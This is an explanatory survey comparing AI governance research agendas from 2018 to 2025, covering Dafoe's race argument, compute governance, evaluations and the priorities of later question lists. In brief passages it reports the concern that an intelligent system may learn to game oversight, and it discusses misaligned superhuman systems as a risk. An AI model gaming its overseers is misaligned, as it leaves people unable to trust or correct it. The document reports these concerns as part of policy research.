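# AI governance research agendas, 2018 to 2025, and how their priorities changed

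## What AI governance research agendas are and which ones are compared

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions through which people make and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. The term also refers to the young field that studies them. Dafoe (2018) still called scholarly attention to the subject negligible in *AI Governance*, a research agenda written at the University of Oxford. A research agenda is a published statement of which questions a field should work on. Researchers have since written many more, directing newcomers to subjects as varied as the history of nuclear strategy, the reach of Californian law, tamper-proof chips and a worldwide stop to AI development.

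The documents differ in purpose and scope as well as in date, so changes from one to the next do not necessarily show that the field grew more practical year by year.

### Basic concepts

Dafoe distinguishes AI governance, which studies the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use AI, from AI safety, which covers the technical questions of how to build it. For example, a safety researcher might train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, while a governance researcher might ask whether the law should require such refusals and who would check.

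Some technical work also counts as governance research. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines "technical AI governance" as technical analysis and tools that support governance. One example is watermarking, which marks AI-generated content with a signal that a detector can pick up but people cannot perceive. Policymakers like the idea, but it is uncertain whether current methods do what they want. The paper excludes work that directly makes AI systems safer, except where it also serves governance.

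*Transformative AI*, in Dafoe's usage, is advanced AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. Some writers reserve the word "transformative" for changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and others apply it to the routine reorganisation of an industry. Dafoe deliberately chose a threshold between these, low enough to keep researchers alert to small beginnings, since most people would not have found the first steam engines revolutionary. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. *Compute* means the hardware and processing that developers use to train and run models, in practice mostly specialised chips in data centres.

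Four more terms concern checking, and one example shows how they differ. Suppose a company says that its new model cannot help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen.

- An *evaluation* is a test of what the model can do, tends to do or causes when people use it. Here, testers would set it relevant tasks and score the answers.
- An *audit* is an examination of the model or the company, against stated criteria, by someone outside the development team. The auditor might look at whether the company ran the tests that its own policy requires.
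- A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Test results would be part of the evidence, and the argument would have to explain why they are enough.
- *Verification* means establishing that a claim is true or that a party keeps to a rule. An inspector might confirm that the model on sale is the model that the testers saw. Between states, the same word covers checks on whether a country is honouring an agreement.

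### How agendas, lists, reviews and catalogues differ

A full research agenda starts from a problem and derives questions from it. Dafoe imagines a leading laboratory that expects to reach superhuman capabilities in strategic fields within 6 to 24 months, and asks what everyone else would need to know by then. The choice of problem also limits the audience. Dafoe wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already prioritized extreme stakes, and warned that a newcomer might need several months to catch up. Funders can use an agenda to see which work lacks funding, and authors can use it to recruit. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect to choose their next projects from their agenda but to make progress on only a small part of it, and they hope others will work on more of it.

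A question list has no common frame. *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) collects 18 project ideas from people at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the research group that had published Dafoe's agenda, and names who proposed each one. Jeffrey Ding, for example, suggests a study of military accidents in which the software worked as designed. He starts with the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board, and he names further cases and a possible data source. A student could begin that study without accepting, or even reading, the other 17 ideas. In a covering post, Anderljung and Carlier addressed junior researchers who wonder what to work on and offered help finding mentors and collaborators.

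A literature review organises what people have already written. Maas (2023), in *Advanced AI Governance*, sorts existing work into studies that clarify the problem, studies that identify options and studies that prescribe policy. He includes research on other technologies if it holds lessons for AI. A review can also guide future work by showing gaps in the research. Where Maas lists an actor or a policy lever without a source, he means that he found little research on it.

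The catalogue of open problems by Reuel and colleagues is the closest to a reference manual. It arranges 38 problem areas in a grid of six capacities that governance needs, including assessment and verification, and four targets (data, compute, models and deployment). Readers such as cryptographers and hardware engineers can use an index by expertise to find the areas relevant to them.

Research agendas and question lists overlap. Barnett and Scher call their document a research agenda and also say that it catalogues about 400 questions. *AI governance and strategy*, by Barnard and Robertson, is a question list, but it opens each theme with a "theory of change", a short account of how work on that theme might reduce risk.

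An agenda's form strongly affects how it covers compute. Dafoe treats compute mainly as one input to forecasts of AI progress, alongside talent, data and time. The 2021 list has four self-contained projects on compute, including one on China's access to advanced chips. The catalogue has a whole column of engineering problems on it, such as how to verify where a chip is. Barnett and Scher ask which compute governments would need to monitor once a halt had begun. Interest in compute may well have grown over those years, but it is hard to measure that growth by comparing a column in a grid with a passage in a survey of politics.

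Not all the documents rank their questions. Dafoe deliberately gives no strong advice on what to work on first, and tells researchers to weigh importance, tractability and neglect against their own skills and interests. Anderljung and Carlier make no strong claim that their ideas are top priorities. Reuel and colleagues take no position on whether the policies behind the problems they list are desirable, and they present their catalogue as a narrower companion to overviews like Dafoe's. The absence of job losses from their grid is therefore not evidence that they consider job losses unimportant. Barnard and Robertson select questions mostly by what Barnard thinks is most useful at the margin. Only Barnett and Scher argue at length that one line of research should come before the rest.

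### The documents compared

The seventh document, *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg and colleagues, 2023), is an academic article on international institutions. It proposes empirical research on how global AI governance works and normative research on the ideals it should meet.

| Date | Author | Body | Intended reader | Length | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
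| August 2018 | Dafoe | GovAI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | Scholars, policymakers and philanthropists concerned with extreme stakes | About 52 pages | Extreme risks from advanced AI |
| June 2021 | Anderljung and Carlier | GovAI | Junior researchers | 18 project ideas | "Longtermist" AI governance, which gives great weight to the distant future |
| May 2023 | Tallberg and colleagues | Stockholm University (lead author) | Scholars of global governance | One article | Empirical and normative study of global AI governance |
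| 2023 | Maas | Institute for Law & AI | Researchers with a question in hand, newcomers, people who draw up syllabuses | Three parts | Published work that bears on the governance of advanced AI |
| Probably early 2024 | Barnard and Robertson | None | People looking for a project | Ten themes | Governance questions relevant to existential risk |
| 2024, journal version 2025 | Reuel and colleagues | Stanford, Oxford and others | Technical researchers and research funders | 38 problem areas | Technical problems only |
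| May 2025 | Barnett and Scher | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley | The US national security community and AI governance researchers | About 80 pages, about 400 questions | Catastrophic and extinction risks, under four scenarios |

Barnard and Robertson's list is more likely to date from early 2024 than from 2023, the year other accounts give. Barnard and Robertson write that the EU's AI Act "has been passed". Negotiators settled its text only in December 2023, and the European Parliament voted on it in March 2024.

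These seven agendas span the period, include every form described above and cover the main views on what to study first. Their standing is uneven. Reuel and colleagues' catalogue has 33 authors and went through journal review. Barnard and Robertson say that neither had ever held a post in AI governance research or implementation, so their list is better evidence of the ideas circulating among newcomers than of expert judgement.

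The comparison could have included four other documents. *AI governance*, by Birkstedt, Minkkinen and colleagues, reviews research on how organisations turn ethical principles into practice and proposes agendas for that literature. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, developed *An applied research agenda for data governance for AI* in 2021. *Corporate governance for frontier AI labs* deals with the internal oversight of AI developers. These three are too specialised to show what their authors would prioritise across the whole field. GovAI also produced a longer list in 2024, *AI Governance Research Ideas (2024)*, by Anderljung and von Knebel. It has 78 questions, according to a summary on a personal website, but a summary doesn't give enough detail for a comparison.

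The larger limits of this selection are its language and its narrow network of writers. Most of the seven agendas come from British and American institutions, all are in English, and none presents a Chinese view of what to study, although several discuss China. The writers also know one another's work rather well. Dafoe thanks Matthijs Maas, who wrote the 2023 review, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, which published the 2025 agenda. He also thanks Ben Garfinkel and Robert Trager, who wrote the 2024 catalogue with Anderljung and others. Dafoe's intended readers include the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and both question lists appeared on that movement's online forum. Agreement among several of these documents that extreme risks deserve attention therefore partly reflects a shared starting point,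 and it should count for less than agreement among unconnected writers.

This comparison cannot include unpublished agendas. Maas says that a significant portion of the key work in the field is unpublished, and estimates that his review captures at best about 70 per cent of the research on many of the questions it covers. AI companies and governments presumably have their own unpublished research priorities, which may be quite different from the published ones.

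### Outside events, 2022 to 2024

The later documents repeatedly mention five events. In October 2022 the United States imposed controls on exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Barnard and Robertson say the policy aimed to widen the gap between chip production in China and in the United States and its allies, and to keep certain technology from the Chinese military. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought general-purpose AI to a mass public. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where the United States, China and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. *Position* (2024), a paper on the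 need for technical talent in AI governance, cites a Stanford count of AI-related laws across 128 countries that rose from one in 2016 to 28 by 2023. Dafoe's agenda and the 2021 list predate all five events. Tallberg and colleagues wrote after the chip controls and the release of ChatGPT but before the other three.

### Five positions and four disputes

Dafoe argues that the politics of transformative AI should come first because competition among firms and states could lead developers to neglect safety. Barnard and Robertson, along with parts of the 2021 list, lean toward decisions that governments and companies already face, such as how to write standards. Reuel and colleagues argue that technical tools are needed because policymakers often lack the means to carry out what they propose. Barnett and Scher want research to prepare an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI development.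 The remaining position starts from legitimacy, power and the harms AI already causes. Of the seven documents, the normative half of the article by Tallberg and colleagues is closest to this position.

Four disputes cut across these positions. Barnett and Scher would use controls on computing chips to enforce a halt, whereas Barnard and Robertson suspect that chips may become less of a bottleneck. Researchers also disagree about whether evaluations, audits and safety cases can show that a system is safe. Barnard and Robertson worry that developers will game the tests and give everyone else a false sense of security. On rivalry between the United States and China, some researchers want to protect an American lead, while others fear race dynamics, in which each side spends less on safety in order to get ahead. Researchers also dispute whether states can design international agreements on AI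 and verify compliance. Barnard doubts that such agreements will matter very much, but Barnett and Scher's favoured plan requires one.

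## The case for studying the politics of transformative AI first

Dafoe finished a first draft of his agenda in July 2017, about a year before he released version 1.0. The case for studying politics first rests on his view that the danger comes mostly from how firms and states treat one another and their citizens. He does not rank the agenda's questions, so he never says outright that researchers should study politics first.

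### The scenario and the four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe describes a laboratory that is 6 to 24 months from superhuman capabilities in strategic fields, which might include lie detection, the manipulation of social networks, cyber-operations, the analysis of intelligence images, persuasion, engineering and AI research itself. The laboratory expects breakthroughs but does not know which will come first, how several modest ones might combine, or how hard it will be to build the systems safely. Dafoe defines the AI governance problem as preparing for this situation and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

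Dafoe does not claim that the scenario is close. In the survey of AI researchers that he cites, the median respondent gave about a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within ten years, and about 25 per cent within twenty. He warns that nobody had shown these respondents to be good forecasters, but he thinks that odds of this size still justify preparation. His 2019 slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, illustrate the point with two physicists who disagreed in 1939 about a nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi put the chance of one at 10 per cent and thought it conservative to play the possibility down. Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume that it would happen and take precautions.

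The agenda has four sources of catastrophe:

- *Robust totalitarianism.* Lie detection, social manipulation, ubiquitous sensors and autonomous weapons could move power from publics to leaders. Dictators have historically needed soldiers who were willing to fire on a crowd, and autonomous weapons would remove that check.
- *Great-power war.* A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive capability may be tempted to attack first. AI could also speed up a crisis until people can no longer manage it.
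- *Misaligned superhuman systems.* Developers could build systems whose goals do not fully match human values, which could lead to human extinction or another permanent loss.
- *Erosion of values through competition.* Each actor repeatedly has to choose between what it cares about and what would help it keep up with its rivals. In a later chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe gives privacy, equality and sustainability as values that economic competition may already be wearing away.

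Of these four dangers, only misalignment is a failure of engineering. A perfectly obedient system could still help a dictator repress a population or help a general find an enemy's missiles. Dafoe separates accident risks, which arise from the design of a particular system, from systemic risks, which arise when many agents compete and cooperate. AI could make nuclear war more likely without any malfunction or misuse if it changed the strategic situation faster than states could adapt. The best argument for giving politics priority is probably that success in technical safety would address only one of the four dangers.

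The argument does not depend on superintelligence. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris published as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (2018), Dafoe told sceptics that even if research on algorithms stopped and chips no longer improved, more data, sensors and computing capacity could produce mass unemployment, a few global monopolies, pervasive surveillance and less stable nuclear deterrence. He suggested that deterrence could weaken because better analysis of satellite images and undersea sensors might reveal most missile submarines and mobile launchers, the weapons that states rely on to survive a first strike.

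Dafoe treats all these dangers as externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. These harms also cross borders and generations. He concludes that the right institutions could radically reduce the risks, and that without them perhaps only a "technical miracle" would be enough. That is a very strong claim, and he does not estimate how much any particular institution would reduce any particular risk. He also cautions that his focus on extreme risks does not imply that they are probable or matter most.

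### Three clusters and nine areas

Dafoe divides the field into three clusters and compares them to what the builders of a new city need. The builders need to know about their materials, such as the price and strength of steel, which corresponds to the technical landscape. They need to understand what developers, residents and businesses want, and how these groups might harm one another or cooperate, which corresponds to AI politics. They also need a master plan attractive enough for everyone to agree on, which corresponds to AI ideal governance.

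| Cluster | Area | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | 1. Mapping technical possibilities | Will transformative capabilities arrive together or one at a time? |
| | 2. Assessing AI progress | How does progress depend on compute, talent, data and time? |
| | 3. AI safety | How much performance must a developer give up to make a system safe? |
| AI politics | 4. Domestic and mass politics | Will surveillance and persuasion by AI make totalitarian governments more durable? |
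| | 5. International political economy | How will countries without a large AI industry try to get a share of the gains? |
| | 6. International security | What could start a race between states, and how could they avoid or end one? |
| AI ideal governance | 7. Values and principles | What do publics, companies and governments each want from AI? |
| | 8. Institutions and mechanisms | How can an institution provide security and still resist capture by a tyrant? |
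| | 9. Positive visions | How can people describe the gains from cooperation simply enough to motivate it? |

The comparison shows why Dafoe expects most research to draw on more than one cluster. A master plan fails if it needs steel that nobody can make or if the developers can block it. He calls the technical landscape the foundation for the other two clusters, but he introduces the question of how AI will affect international security with the words "potentially most importantly." These remarks hint at two different rankings, one led by the technical landscape and the other by international security.

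The first area shows how much the political questions depend on technical ones. Research on the order in which capabilities will arrive is wasted if many arrive at once. Dafoe lists several ways this could happen, including an *overhang*, a stock of some necessary input that lies idle until another input catches up. He illustrates it with a progress function f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z), in which the scarcest input limits the result. Suppose X is the quality of algorithms and Z is the amount of hardware. If Z is already high and X and Y are low, more hardware has no immediate effect. A breakthrough in X and Y would then bring a sudden jump, and governments that had watched only past performance would have no warning.

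Dafoe uses Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957, to illustrate the role of public opinion in AI politics. American intelligence already knew about Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower's administration, which did not want a space race, tried to persuade the public that the satellite was unimportant. Yet within months the United States had reoriented its technology policy and created the research agency now called DARPA. Voters may therefore push leaders into a race they would prefer to avoid. International political economy covers cases in which AI brings wealth but not yet a strategic military benefit. Dafoe expects security concerns to dominate once AI brings such a benefit.

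Ideal governance is the least developed cluster in the agenda and, Dafoe says, among the people then working on the subject. Dafoe (2018) had earlier called it "AI governance" in *Governing the AI Revolution*, the abstract of a talk he gave that January, and described it as the study of options for governing AI globally. In the August agenda, the question is what people would build if they could cooperate well enough, which is more ambitious and more abstract.

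### Compute, measurement and outside oversight

The middle of the agenda is more technical than its reputation as a political document suggests. Dafoe wants researchers to measure the inputs to AI progress separately for each important company and country, and he cites two trends in compute. The research group AI Impacts found that computing power per dollar had recently been doubling every 3 to 5 years, compared with every 1.2 years over a 25-year period. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found that the total compute used to train leading systems had been doubling every 3.5 months. At these rates, cheaper hardware could explain very little of the growth in training compute, which implies that developers were mostly buying or renting more hardware.

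Dafoe wants researchers to build such figures into models of progress and to test the models by making explicit predictions and scoring them. He mentions only briefly that compute could be controlled, when he asks how governments or firms might close off AI research or "assets (like compute)".

Dafoe's appendix on forecasting sets a standard for warning signs of important events. A good warning sign is a target that AI will almost certainly have reached if the event has happened or is close, and almost certainly won't have reached otherwise. Dafoe notes that a target loses its value if developers can reach it by a shortcut unrelated to the event. For example, a test score might rise because a developer trained for the test.

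Dafoe asks for a *safety production function*, which would show how much safety a developer gets from a given amount of money, time, talent, testing and restraint. He groups opinions by how much they expect safety to cost. If safety is easy, it adds perhaps 1 to 10 per cent to the cost of a system. In the medium case it adds 10 to 100 per cent, and people disagree about whether market pressure, lawsuits and regulation after a few accidents would make companies pay. In the hard case it costs more than the system itself, and Dafoe compares the task to a moon landing without a single test launch. Governments have to change less if safety is cheap, but a steep trade-off between safety and performance might require what he calls more extreme solutions.

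Dafoe presents outside oversight as an unsolved problem. He asks whether outsiders will be able to observe the features that make a system safe, since agreements between rivals would depend on it. He also asks whether engineers could separate a system's objectives from its capabilities, so that inspectors could examine what the system is for without learning the trade secrets behind what it can do. He reports the concern that tests alone may not be enough, because overseers may not recognise a problem in a complex system and an intelligent system may learn to game the oversight. Evaluation and verification were therefore already research topics in 2018, but Dafoe treated them as unknowns that would decide which political arrangements were possible, and gave little guidance on how an engineer might build them.

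### The race argument

The argument that links these areas runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI may bring great wealth or military power, and much of the gain may go to whoever has it first. Dafoe defines a technology race by large gains from relative advantage.
2. Competitors in such a race have reason to give up other things for a better chance of winning. These include safety, transparency, accountability and democracy.
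3. Making an advanced system safe probably takes time and resources.
4. A careful developer therefore risks losing to a careless one, and each of them takes less care than it would take without the other.
5. If the resulting system causes a catastrophe, most of the harm falls on people outside the race, so the competitors' own calculations leave out most of the cost.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020, first version 2016), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn write that developers who took less care would invest less in safety research, accept fewer delays to install and test controls, and avoid controls that use up computing power or make the system perform worse.

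Much depends on the third step. In a 2017 talk, Dafoe presented a conjecture that developers could align a system fairly easily if they had enough time to test the finished version, as drug companies test a medicine, but would find it almost impossible without that time. If the conjecture is right, a race is disastrous because it takes away the time developers need for testing. The argument is weaker at both ends of the range of opinion Dafoe described. If making a system safe takes only a few per cent more effort, even a hurried developer can probably do it. If no realistic amount of testing would work, slowing the race only postpones the failure, and the argument becomes one for stopping. Dafoe rejected that option in the same talk because he considered stopping AI progress politically infeasible.

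Dafoe calls the common assumption that danger rises as the leader's margin shrinks plausible and important, but he asks researchers whether it is robust. If the final safety tests take six months, a laboratory with a two-year lead can run them and still finish first, while one with a month's lead cannot. However, a note in the agenda cites a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart. The model doesn't refute the conjecture, because intense effort is not the same as neglect of safety, but it does show that the result depends on how a modeller sets up the race. A leader also has to know that it is ahead, and Dafoe asks how confident any team could be about its rivals' progress.

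If small margins between developers are dangerous, the leaders have a safety reason to stop their methods from spreading, and Dafoe says that stopping the spread would arguably be preferable. If small margins are not dangerous, secrecy has the same drawbacks without that justification. A government could also use the conjecture that small margins are dangerous to present an ordinary wish to stay ahead as a contribution to safety.

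Studying races poses a further difficulty, because research that describes international competition as a race may, in a small way, encourage one. Dafoe explained to Wiblin and Harris that a state can start racing merely because it believes that others already are. His example was President Putin's remark that whoever led in AI would rule the world, which newspapers and security officials took very seriously. Putin had made the remark at a televised event while commenting on students' science projects, and had also said that Russia would share its AI with the world. Dafoe chose to discuss the possibility of a race carefully, since he thought the risks too large to ignore.

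This part of the agenda ends with ways to avoid or leave a race, from informal norms to treaties. It covers four models of international institution and six conditions that would make cooperation more likely.

### Why the institutions should come early

Dafoe's main reply to those who accept the race argument but would rather wait until the technology is clearer before designing institutions for it is that rules are easier to agree on while the stakes are low. For example, a company or country might promise now to share a future fortune that it would refuse to give up once it had the money. The promise is easier to make now because nobody knows who will own the most valuable AI systems, people care less about distant gains than about present ones, and an extra billion means little to someone who already has a trillion.

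The other reason is that, as Dafoe said in his 2017 talk, those with the power to enact an ideal governance proposal might reject it, so its designers have to work with them and get their agreement. In the agenda, he asks what would assure powerful actors that a plan is compatible with their interests. Likewise, a reliable way to inspect a rival's AI system would change nothing if no government or company with such a system had a reason to admit the inspectors. Political research can show who would need to agree and what they would want in return.

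This is a good reason to start political research early, but it does not show that technical work should wait. Dafoe thinks states are more likely to cooperate when they can easily check compliance, so nobody may want an agreement partly because there is no tool for checking compliance. People who design an institution early also know less about what it will have to govern, and Dafoe concedes that advanced AI could change the problem enough to make earlier ideas about governance less relevant.

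Designing anything also requires some idea of what it should achieve, and people disagree about values. Bostrom and colleagues try to make progress without settling that disagreement by asking how the prospect of superintelligence should change a person's priorities, whatever those priorities are now. Let X be the weight that someone gives to economic equality today, and Y the circumstances that superintelligence would bring. Bostrom and colleagues look for a reasonably simple function f_Y(X) that gives the weight the same person should give to equality in those circumstances. In the simplest case, f_Y(X) = X + c, so a socialist and a libertarian both shift by c in the same direction but still disagree. The paper calls this approach a "vector field" because it assigns a direction of movement to every starting point. If each ideology needed its own unrelated answer, the function would be only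 a look-up table and the method would fail.

Bostrom and colleagues group the desirable properties of policy, which they call desiderata, under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Dafoe lists eleven of them in the agenda, including AI safety, rapid progress, universal benefit, continuity, wisdom and adaptability. Another is "conditional stabilization", the ability to stabilise the world if a serious risk of catastrophe appears. Bostrom and colleagues suggest this might involve central control of a dangerous technology or a monitoring system that catches anyone about to use it destructively. They exclude from the desiderata changes that nobody would want everyone to adopt. For example, two rivals might each gain a stronger reason to attack the other, but more attacks would not be a sensible aim for policy.

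These desiderata are far from a plan, and the paper leaves concrete policy options to further work. In *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader on the online forum LessWrong could not tell what share of the important desiderata Bostrom and colleagues thought they had found, or why they thought it worthwhile to list them so early. The complaint about completeness is fair, since the paper does not claim to give a full list. Listing them early is more defensible if institutions are easier to shape before anyone has much to lose.

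A deeper problem is the tension Dafoe sees between two basic principles, security and autonomy. He says preventing catastrophe may require centralised control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects with the power to shut them down. Yet a powerful central authority with extensive surveillance is close to the totalitarianism he fears. He recognises this, and asks for the stabilising arrangement that infringes least on people's freedom and for institutions that can resist capture. The agenda lists familiar protections such as elections, independent courts and divided powers, but does not explain how they would work in a body strong enough to restrain a great power.

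### The fourth area, policy

The 2019 slides keep the three clusters and add a fourth area, policy, which Dafoe defines as the "translation of long-term goals into concrete near-term policy actions". They also list twenty political challenges from near-term AI. Some, such as job losses, surveillance and strategic stability, come from the agenda. Nine fall under a new heading, the politics of algorithms, which covers privacy, fairness, accountability and similar subjects that did not have their own area in 2018.

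His example of policy is the *windfall clause*, a commitment by a company to distribute profits above a very high threshold, say a trillion dollars a year, to all of humanity. The slides describe adoption as nearly costless, presumably because hardly any company expects to earn that much. This applies the argument about low stakes to a specific contract, and it has the same weakness. A company that did reach the threshold would have an enormous incentive to escape its promise and plenty of money for lawyers. The project therefore had to address essential practical questions, such as whether company law permits the clause and who should receive the money.

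The new area reflected a shift in emphasis more than a change in Dafoe's views. He had already said in 2017 that long-term problems often look like near-term ones "magnified a hundred-fold", and that the near term was often the most appropriate place to act on long-term insights. His handbook chapter later used the term "scalable governance" for this idea of working on pressing problems in ways that will also help with extreme ones. The chapter also broadened the risk of totalitarianism to include inequality and social turbulence. At least in Dafoe's own work, practical policy grew out of the long-term agenda rather than replacing it. His slides are weaker evidence about the rest of the field because they mostly show one research group's work.

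### Whether the questions are too broad to answer

Many questions in the agenda would be hard to settle. Philosophers have spent more than two thousand years debating what humanity's common values are, and nobody can run an experiment on a race between superintelligent systems. In the 2018 interview, Wiblin raised a similar objection, suggesting to Dafoe that some listeners would think the whole subject too speculative to be worth studying yet. Dafoe agreed that forecasts ten years ahead need large margins of error. He said that his group had made little visible progress because its members were busy building the field, and that it had many promising ideas not yet written up. This was a weak answer because outsiders could not check it.

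The agenda's advice to weigh importance, tractability and neglect allows a better one, because Dafoe explains what each word means:

- A question is more likely to be *important* if it may reveal a consideration that changes the whole picture, or if it bears directly on an urgent policy decision.
- It is more likely to be *tractable* if the researcher can describe a definite strategy for answering it, can study it in isolation, or can reduce it to facts that someone could settle.
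- It is more likely to be *neglected* if the answer would not directly add to anyone's profit or power, and if it falls outside the usual interests of established disciplines.

This advice favours narrow questions over broad ones such as "How can the world avoid an AI race?" A historian could ask why states failed to agree on international control of nuclear weapons in 1946, and an economist could test whether the conjecture about small margins holds in different models. The slides show several projects of this size, including two that asked questions whose answers other people can check. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed the public about which organisations it trusted to develop AI, and another group asked how the American government can influence AI companies and how the companies can influence the government.

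Answering small questions does not necessarily answer the large one. In a journal article about the agenda, Dafoe warns that lessons from past attempts to govern technology may transfer poorly to AI, which involves different countries, more private companies and broader interests. His advice on tractability is also in tension with his remark to Wiblin that researchers should look where they dropped their keys, not where the lamplight is. Researchers in a discipline that rewards experiments and large data sets will tend to choose the questions that are easiest to study, and those may be the least important.

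In the same interview, Dafoe said the highest priority at the time was what his colleague Carrick Flynn called "disentangling" research, which separates a confused problem into clear questions. This work might connect the pieces, but he said it was hard to do at scale. Five years later, Maas's *Advanced AI Governance* still aimed to help "disentangle and consolidate the field". This suggests that many finished projects had not yet produced a shared picture of the problem. It does not prove that the original questions were too broad, since any growing literature needs some tidying. The objection remains strongest against ideal governance, where the central questions are about what people ought to want and cannot easily be reduced to facts.

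## The case for working on decisions that governments and companies face now

Dafoe works backwards from a future crisis to the questions people should study today. A researcher can also start with a decision that a minister, regulator or company board is about to make, and find out what they need to know to make it well. By 2024 there were many such decisions. Besides the European and American measures, *Position* mentions a new Chinese regulation on generative AI and voluntary commitments by major AI companies to the American government.

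No one who wrote a question list defends this approach at length. The case for it comes from the reasons they give for individual questions. Their lists also include history, forecasting and some speculation about the distant future.

### The compute projects of 2021

Anderljung and Carlier's research ideas range from the influence of nuclear strategists in the early Cold War to technology that could read minds. The four on compute, which Anderljung wrote, were the closest to decisions governments were already considering. He thought compute was a promising target because hardware is easier to detect than talent or ideas and comes from a few suppliers.

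One project concerns *compute funds*, through which a government gives academics, safety researchers or other chosen groups preferential access to computing power. Supporters hoped such funds would let academics do advanced research and scrutinise the work of corporate laboratories. Anderljung asked why a government should provide computing power instead of money that researchers could spend as they liked. One possible reason is that a government might get a better price by buying in bulk. Another is that academics might underspend on computing because of administrative obstacles or because funders prefer to pay for graduate students. But academics have an incentive to maximise citations, and hiring a postdoctoral researcher may produce more citations than an expensive training run. If so, a fund alone might not produce the scrutiny its supporters wanted.

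Governments were already interested in this question. The US Congress had told a task force to consider a national research cloud, and Britain and the EU were considering similar schemes. Fourteen months later, Heim and Anderljung's *Future of Compute Review* (2022) gave GovAI's response to a British government call for evidence on compute. Effective Thesis' *Governance of artificial intelligence*, a page of topics for students, includes the question about funds. An official or a student can easily take up a question this specific, but neither example shows that the research changed a government's decision.

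Another project concerns what chip makers and cloud companies should do about dangerous uses of their products. They could check who their customers are, as banks do. Anderljung also describes a scheme by Shahar Avin in which controls become stricter as a customer's access to compute grows. A regulator would require large users to report what they were doing, make false reports illegal and carry out spot checks. Amazon's decision in early 2021 to stop hosting the social network Parler suggested a weakness in any such scheme. Parler, whose users had helped organise the storming of the US Capitol, was back online with another provider after about a month. Anderljung concluded that customers would probably leave strict jurisdictions, which made international coordination more important.

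The project on China's access to advanced chips starts from work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, whose researchers argued that the United States and its allies should keep China dependent on imported chips and use that dependence to monitor or restrict certain uses. Anderljung wanted governments to use this power sparingly. He guessed that American officials would find restraint very difficult, and that heavy use would force China to invest in its own chip industry. The United States imposed export controls in October 2022, sixteen months after the list, which let researchers begin comparing his guess with events.

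### Ten themes and their track records

Barnard and Robertson apply a similar approach across most of the field. The table gives one question from each of their ten themes and why they think the theme may matter.

| Theme | Why it may matter | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Rules have reduced accidents in industries such as aviation | How far do standards from NIST, the American standards agency, reduce accident rates on average? |
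| Compute | Governments may be able to steer AI development by controlling or tracking chips | Could China restrict exports of raw materials for chips to win looser American controls? |
| Corporate governance | Companies understand their own operations better than regulators do | Would shareholders sue a company that put safety ahead of profit? |
| International agreements | Companies may move to lax jurisdictions, and states may race | What made the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals so effective? |
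| Misuse | It is unclear how likely misuse is to cause an existential catastrophe | Did terrorist attacks become more common as internet access and search engines improved? |
| Evaluation | Tests may reveal dangerous capabilities or misalignment | How can testers prevent cheating like Volkswagen's in emissions tests? |
| China | The chance of a Chinese lead affects the case for slowing down elsewhere | Why did Tsinghua's chip-making group fail, and will other Chinese manufacturers fail the same way? |
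| Information security | Companies may race less if they expect to keep their secrets | Have any companies taken fewer safety precautions because they feared hackers? |
| Forecasting | Leaders need to know how fast AI may develop | Why do nearly all economists doubt that AI will cause explosive growth? |
| Governance after transformative AI | Institutions may need to be ready before an abrupt change | How might the law come to protect digital minds, now that British law recognises octopuses as sentient? |

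Most of these questions are about how well something that already exists has worked. Barnard and Robertson mainly object that earlier work on regulation consists of case studies. They know of no statistical estimate of how much, on average, a new American regulator or a federal rule reduces accidents. Anyone who studied only aviation would probably overestimate the effect, since people choose aviation as an example because it became so safe. An average also has to include industries where regulation achieved little.

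Barnard and Robertson admit that such an estimate is hard to make. Good data are scarce, and so are natural experiments, in which chance or circumstance exposes similar industries to different rules. Governments also tend to act after a run of bad accidents, when the accident rate might have fallen anyway. Barnard and Robertson still want some people to try, because they think that without this work everyone should be extremely uncertain about the value of standards that lack the force of law.

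The longer GovAI list of 2024 has a similar mix of subjects. According to its introduction, reproduced in the LessWrong post *list of lists of project ideas in ai safety*, many governance researchers have more ideas than time. Judging by an online summary, Anderljung and von Knebel chose some topics that could be written almost directly into a bill, such as the amount of compute that should trigger regulation, and others that could not, such as the nationalisation of AI and explosive economic growth.

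### How far the field had turned to proposals by 2023

The three parts of *Advanced AI Governance* help show how much of the literature was about concrete decisions. In the first part, Maas collects work on what he calls strategic parameters, the features of the world that determine which interventions would be suitable or possible. These include how quickly AI will progress, who is likely to build the most advanced systems, and when rules are likely to be effective. The second part covers the important actors, the levers each has, and how others might influence those actors. The third covers priorities, general advice on designing rules, and specific proposals such as licences, pauses and international research centres.

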